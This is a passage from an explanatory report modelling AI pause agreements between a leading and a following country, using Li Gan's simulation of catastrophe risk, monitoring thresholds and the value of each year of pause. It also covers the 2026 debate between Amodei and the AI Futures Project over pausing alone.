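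With Gan's payoffs and the same ratio of risks, the chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating is:

(1.4 − 1.75P) / (2 + 0.5P)

| Risk of a race | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 55% | 19% |
| 56–80% | No chance is high enough |
| Above 80% | None needed |

At first, higher risk makes cheating easier to deter, because the race that follows discovery is worse for the cheater too. Just above 56%, the victim fears that race too much to respond. The agreement becomes secure again above 80%, because neither country would want to advance even if the other waited.

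At a 10% risk, the countries gain too little from the pause to justify the monitoring needed for a 60% chance of detection. With Gan's monitoring cost, the risk of a race has to be at least about 28% for the agreement to be worthwhile even at the start. Cheaper monitoring would lower this threshold, and different values for control or survival would change every figure in the table.

Gan finds a similar pattern using the risks from the simulation of the two countries' progress, where a race carries an 80% risk and a completed 36-month pause only 2.3%. At the start, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume in response to cheating, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the leader's threat to resume becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement is then worth its monitoring cost until month 10.4.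 In a milder version of the simulation, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth less, and the agreement lasts only 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

In Gan's model, countries may fail to cooperate even when the pause is worthwhile and the threat to resume is believable. If each country expects the other to advance, both race, because neither can do better by stopping alone.

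## What a pause achieves while a rival keeps going

In the running example so far, a restriction has removed a fixed 40% of the risk. Most proposals would only delay AI, and a delay makes people safer only if they use the time to learn something. A rival who keeps working can use the same time to advance. *Agreements Have a Clock*, the source of the game in which two countries choose to pause or advance, also simulates both effects.

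### A leader and a follower

Li Gan simulates the period between the arrival of an AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and the arrival of one that outperforms top human experts in virtually every field. At full speed, the leading country gets from the first to the second in 18 months.

Computing power drives progress, and it doubles every six months. Developers divide it between serving customers, capability research, and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety. Quadrupling the research computing only doubles the pace, but research becomes ten times as productive between the two milestones because AI does more of it. The leader therefore takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second.

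Danger has two sources. State hazard is the monthly danger of having an AI of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research at the ordinary rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later stage by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. If a pause moves all the capability computing into safety research, safety's share of computing rises from 5% to 55%. Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, so learning is only about 2.2 times as fast, but a year at that rate still cuts later hazards by 89%.

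These rates are judgements. Gan took two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and 40% if outside assessors limit the risk each company may take. Gan then set the speed of safety learning so that a year's pause with ordinary safety research would bring the 75% down to 40%. The simulation shows what follows if a year of learning reduces the risk that much, but it provides no evidence that it would.

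The follower starts six months behind, never slows down unless it has agreed to, and accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. Its progress comes from its own research and from borrowing, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. At the start, borrowing supplies 81% of its progress. If the leader halts, there is less to borrow as the gap closes, and the follower has to cover the last part mostly through its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the ratio of the catch-up time to the original lead is:

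(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's borrowed progress divided by the progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If u is 3.9, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

The 12-month figure is also an input from the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked backwards from it to the amount of borrowing. In the simplified version, borrowing would have to supply 58% of the follower's progress if the lead were eight months instead of six, and 94% if it were four months.

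### One country pausing and two countries pausing

The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. Gan's main results assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the final milestone, perhaps because that country can then defend itself and others against its rival's AI.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, freed computing power goes to customers | 71% |
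| Leader pauses for 12 months, freed computing power goes to safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months with safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5% |

A lone pause removes 51 percentage points of risk, and a joint pause of the same length removes 53. The rival's participation adds almost nothing in the first year because the leader's own development accounts for 67 of the original 80 points. The rival is too far behind to be very dangerous before the leader finishes.

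The rival matters after 12 months, because a longer lone pause would let the follower overtake. A joint pause can run longer, and its second year removes another 20 points. In this simulation, joint participation mainly makes a longer pause possible. Under the participation share used earlier, by contrast, a country doing half of the dangerous work got half of the protection by stopping.

How the leader uses its computers matters far more in the first year than whether the follower joins. If the leader spends the pause serving customers, the risk falls by only nine points and the follower overtakes the leader.

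### The threshold for each extra year

Suppose a complete stop to capability research costs each resident $20,000 a year. This illustrative figure is ten times the annual cost in the running example, which spreads $20,000 over a decade. With a life valued at $10 million, the threshold for each year of the pause is $20,000 / (r × $10 million), where r is the fraction of a race's risk that the year removes.

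The first year, when one country pauses alone, removes 51 of 80 points, or 64% of the risk, so its threshold is about 0.3%. The second year, which requires both countries, removes 20 of 80 points, or 25%, so its threshold is about 0.8%.

Both fractions assume that racing is 80% likely to end in catastrophe, but a government near either threshold faces a much lower risk. Gan also reports a lower-risk case from a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan gives only one comparable result for that case, a 28% risk when the two countries race. Shrinking every hazard in the same proportion produces the same figure. Lowering a 75% risk to 25% cuts the total hazard from 1.39 to 0.29, about a fifth of its size, and a fifth of the hazard behind the 80% risk gives a 28% risk.

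Shrinking the other hazards in the same way leaves a risk of 6.9% after the lone year, 6.3% after a joint year and 1.4% after two joint years. The first year now removes 76% of the risk instead of 64%, and the second removes 17% instead of 25%. As with partial agreements, later cuts matter more when the risk is very high.

The last column of the table gives the threshold for each year, which is the race risk at which the extra protection is worth exactly $20,000.

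| Year of the pause | Threshold using fractions from the 80% case | Threshold with hazards shrunk in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| First, leader alone | 0.3% | 0.25% |
| Second, both countries | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Third, both countries | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Fourth, both countries | 20% | 33% |

Each additional year of a pause is harder to justify than the last, because safety research has less risk left to reduce. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 5% would support a two-year pause but not a third year. A risk of 10–25%, the range Dario Amodei has given for an AI catastrophe, would justify three years but not a fourth. At the running example's cost of $2,000 a year, the risk needed to justify each of the first three years would be about a tenth as high.

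The cost per year may also be lower than it looks, because a pause delays AI by less than its own length. Computing power keeps growing while research stops, so the leader moves faster afterwards. Gan's equations imply that after a pause of L months the leader finishes in month:

12 × log2(2^(L/12) + 1.83)

Without a pause, this gives 18 months. A 12-month pause raises that to 23.2 months, a delay of only 5.2 months, and a 24-month pause raises it to 30.5, a delay of 12.5. If people lose income only because the finished technology arrives late, the first year costs $8,700 instead of $20,000, and its threshold falls to about 0.11%. In the simulation, the benefit of the extra safety knowledge outweighs the harm from this sprint, as long as the pause lasts its full length.

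A slower transition needs a longer pause. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the risk is 87% in a race, 26% with a 24-month joint pause, and 10% with a 36-month joint pause. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the follower, whose safety research is slower. If the agreement also obliges the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the risk with a 36-month pause falls to 1.5%.

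### If the danger outlasts the race

Gan's results change sharply if the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader has finished, so that each country generates risk until it reaches the final milestone itself. A race then ends in catastrophe 99% of the time. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers this to 94%, and a 24-month joint pause lowers it to 79%, compared with 7% for the joint pause under the earlier assumption. The follower resumes after the joint pause with less safety knowledge than the leader and still has the most dangerous stretch ahead of it.

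At face value, two years of joint restraint remove about 20% of the risk, and the average threshold for the two years rises from 0.44% to 2%. The threshold rises less when the risk is close to the break-even level. A fall in risk from 99% to 79% cuts the total hazard by 66%, from about 4.6 to 1.6. If smaller hazards shrink in the same proportion, the two years break even at about 0.6%, compared with 0.42% if the leader's arrival ends the danger. The first year alone breaks even at about 0.5% instead of 0.25%.

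Sharing safety research recovers most of the benefit that a pause loses when a rival keeps going. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, a lone 12-month pause leaves 47% of the risk instead of 94%, and its break-even probability returns to about 0.26%. This is a reason for a country that pauses alone to publish its safety research, even if it does not trust its rival, provided the research does not also make the rival's AI more capable.

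Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on what the first country to finish can do. Gan's example is a defensive intervention that ends the rival's hazard. A government might find that hard to do without starting a war, and Gan explicitly assumes, rather than shows, that the danger ends.

### Domestic rules that raise the world's risk

Governments can also slow AI without stopping it, and Gan compares several ways for the leader to do so while the follower races.

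| Rule for the leader | World risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Part caused by the follower | World risk if the danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| A quarter of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
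| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |

When a follower keeps racing, two of these rules make the world less safe than having no rule. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows development only when it is dangerous, and the other requires research to use models from some months earlier. If there were no follower, the ceiling would cut the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule would cut it to 68%.

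This is because the leader passes through the early, safer stages quickly and slows down near the end, where Gan places three quarters of the hazard. The follower catches up during the slowdown and reaches the same dangerous level with less safety knowledge. The world then has two highly capable programmes running for months, whereas in a race one programme would have passed through this stage in about three months. A pause at the beginning avoids this because both countries' AI is still relatively weak while the leader waits. Limiting capability research to 5% of computing power spreads the delay over the whole period.

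The ceiling and the lag have a negative risk factor, so no probability of catastrophe justifies them for a leader whose rival keeps racing. They could still work in an agreement that slows both countries. Gan's result also doesn't cover a follower that slows down for its own reasons.

Slowing too much has the same effect as slowing too late. Without a rival, the leader would do best to put just 0.06% of its computing power into capability research, which would bring its own risk down to 6%. With a rival, that share would let the follower overtake after about 13.6 months. To keep its lead, the leader needs a constant share of at least 0.85%, which stretches development to 47 months. Even with a quarter of computing power going to safety, the total risk is then 67%, of which 64 percentage points come from the follower.

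A leading country can safely pause alone for longer if it also slows the follower. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's knowledge extends the longest safe lone pause from 12.0 to 15.2 months and lowers the remaining risk from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends the pause to 13.4 months and lowers the risk to 24%. Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost or assess whether it is feasible.

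### The dispute over pausing alone

In late 2026, Amodei and the AI Futures Project both wanted AI development to slow down but disagreed publicly about how much one country could achieve alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that companies admit outside evaluators and that democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models exhibit such behaviour, so he believes even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

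Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) concentrated on American legislation, including risk assessments, audits and the waiting period for new models. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are large, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He wrote that the risks can be "very small" with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

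The next day, Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate hard. If China is determined to race anyway, the group thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

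On 6 December, Amodei opposed an American pause unless it was part of a global one that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but said the United States should try. He expected a more realistic slowdown to come from export and security controls on China, and from China's own fear that AI threatens the Communist Party. Accounts of his post differ on what would gain the extra year or two. The Express Tribune attributes it to a global pause, and EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) to the wider set of controls, in an optimistic scenario. EconoTimes also reports that he doubted a joint halt would last.

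The two sides disagree about how dangerous unrestrained development is, how much a year of safety research achieves, how long the American lead would last, and how bad it would be to lose it. They hardly disagree about the odds of a deal, and even the AI Futures Project thinks its Plan A is unlikely.

The first two determine how long a slowdown must last. If H is the total hazard without a pause and safety knowledge grows by σ a year, a pause must last about ln(H / 0.01) / σ years to bring the risk down to 1%. The table uses Gan's two learning rates and, for comparison, a quarter of the ordinary rate.

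| Risk without a pause | Years needed, all freed computing power goes to safety (σ = 2.23) | Years needed, ordinary safety research (σ = 1.03) | Years needed, a quarter of the ordinary rate (σ = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 3.2 | 13 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 4.8 | 19 |

Amodei's "extra year or two" fits his own 10–25% risk range if learning is fast. The AI Futures Project starts from a higher risk, and Lifland does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. That matches the columns for slower learning, where the required pause is much longer than any plausible lead. The formula also ignores the danger during the pause and the sprint after it. The pause has to be longer in Gan's full simulation, where even a three-year joint pause leaves a 2.3% risk.

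Nobody has measured σ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make AI safe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's proposal amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver should stop.

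The length of the lead depends on whether it comes from computing power or research progress. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a few months' head start in research matters less. Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how much the United States could slow development with that advantage and still stay ahead. In them, a leader stays ahead as long as it puts at least as much computing power into capability research as its rival does. If China used half of its computing power this way, the United States could match it with about 5.6% of its own. Development would then take about 32 months instead of 18.

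The 14-month gain is close to Amodei's year or two and far short of the many years Lifland wants. It shrinks if China pools its chips while American companies compete, an objection Parrack considers. If three equal American companies each had three times China's computing power and shared nothing, each would have to spend about 17% of its computing power on capability research to stay ahead, and the slowdown would gain less than seven months.

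The last disagreement is over how much risk of defeat to accept. Amodei would do almost anything to prevent an authoritarian lead, while the AI Futures Project would accept some risk of one to avoid building dangerous AI. We can compare these positions by calculating how much a lone 12-month pause could raise the chance of defeat and still be worthwhile. Suppose residents value their country's independence at $1 million each, the higher of the two values used earlier. If a race carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the pause is worth about $371,000 to each resident after its cost, so it is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of defeat by more than about 38 percentage points. At a 1% risk, the limit is about six points.

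Gan's 12-month pause would run up to that limit, because it ends when the follower draws level. A government that overestimated its lead by a few months would restart from behind. A shorter pause would leave a margin for error but less time for safety research.
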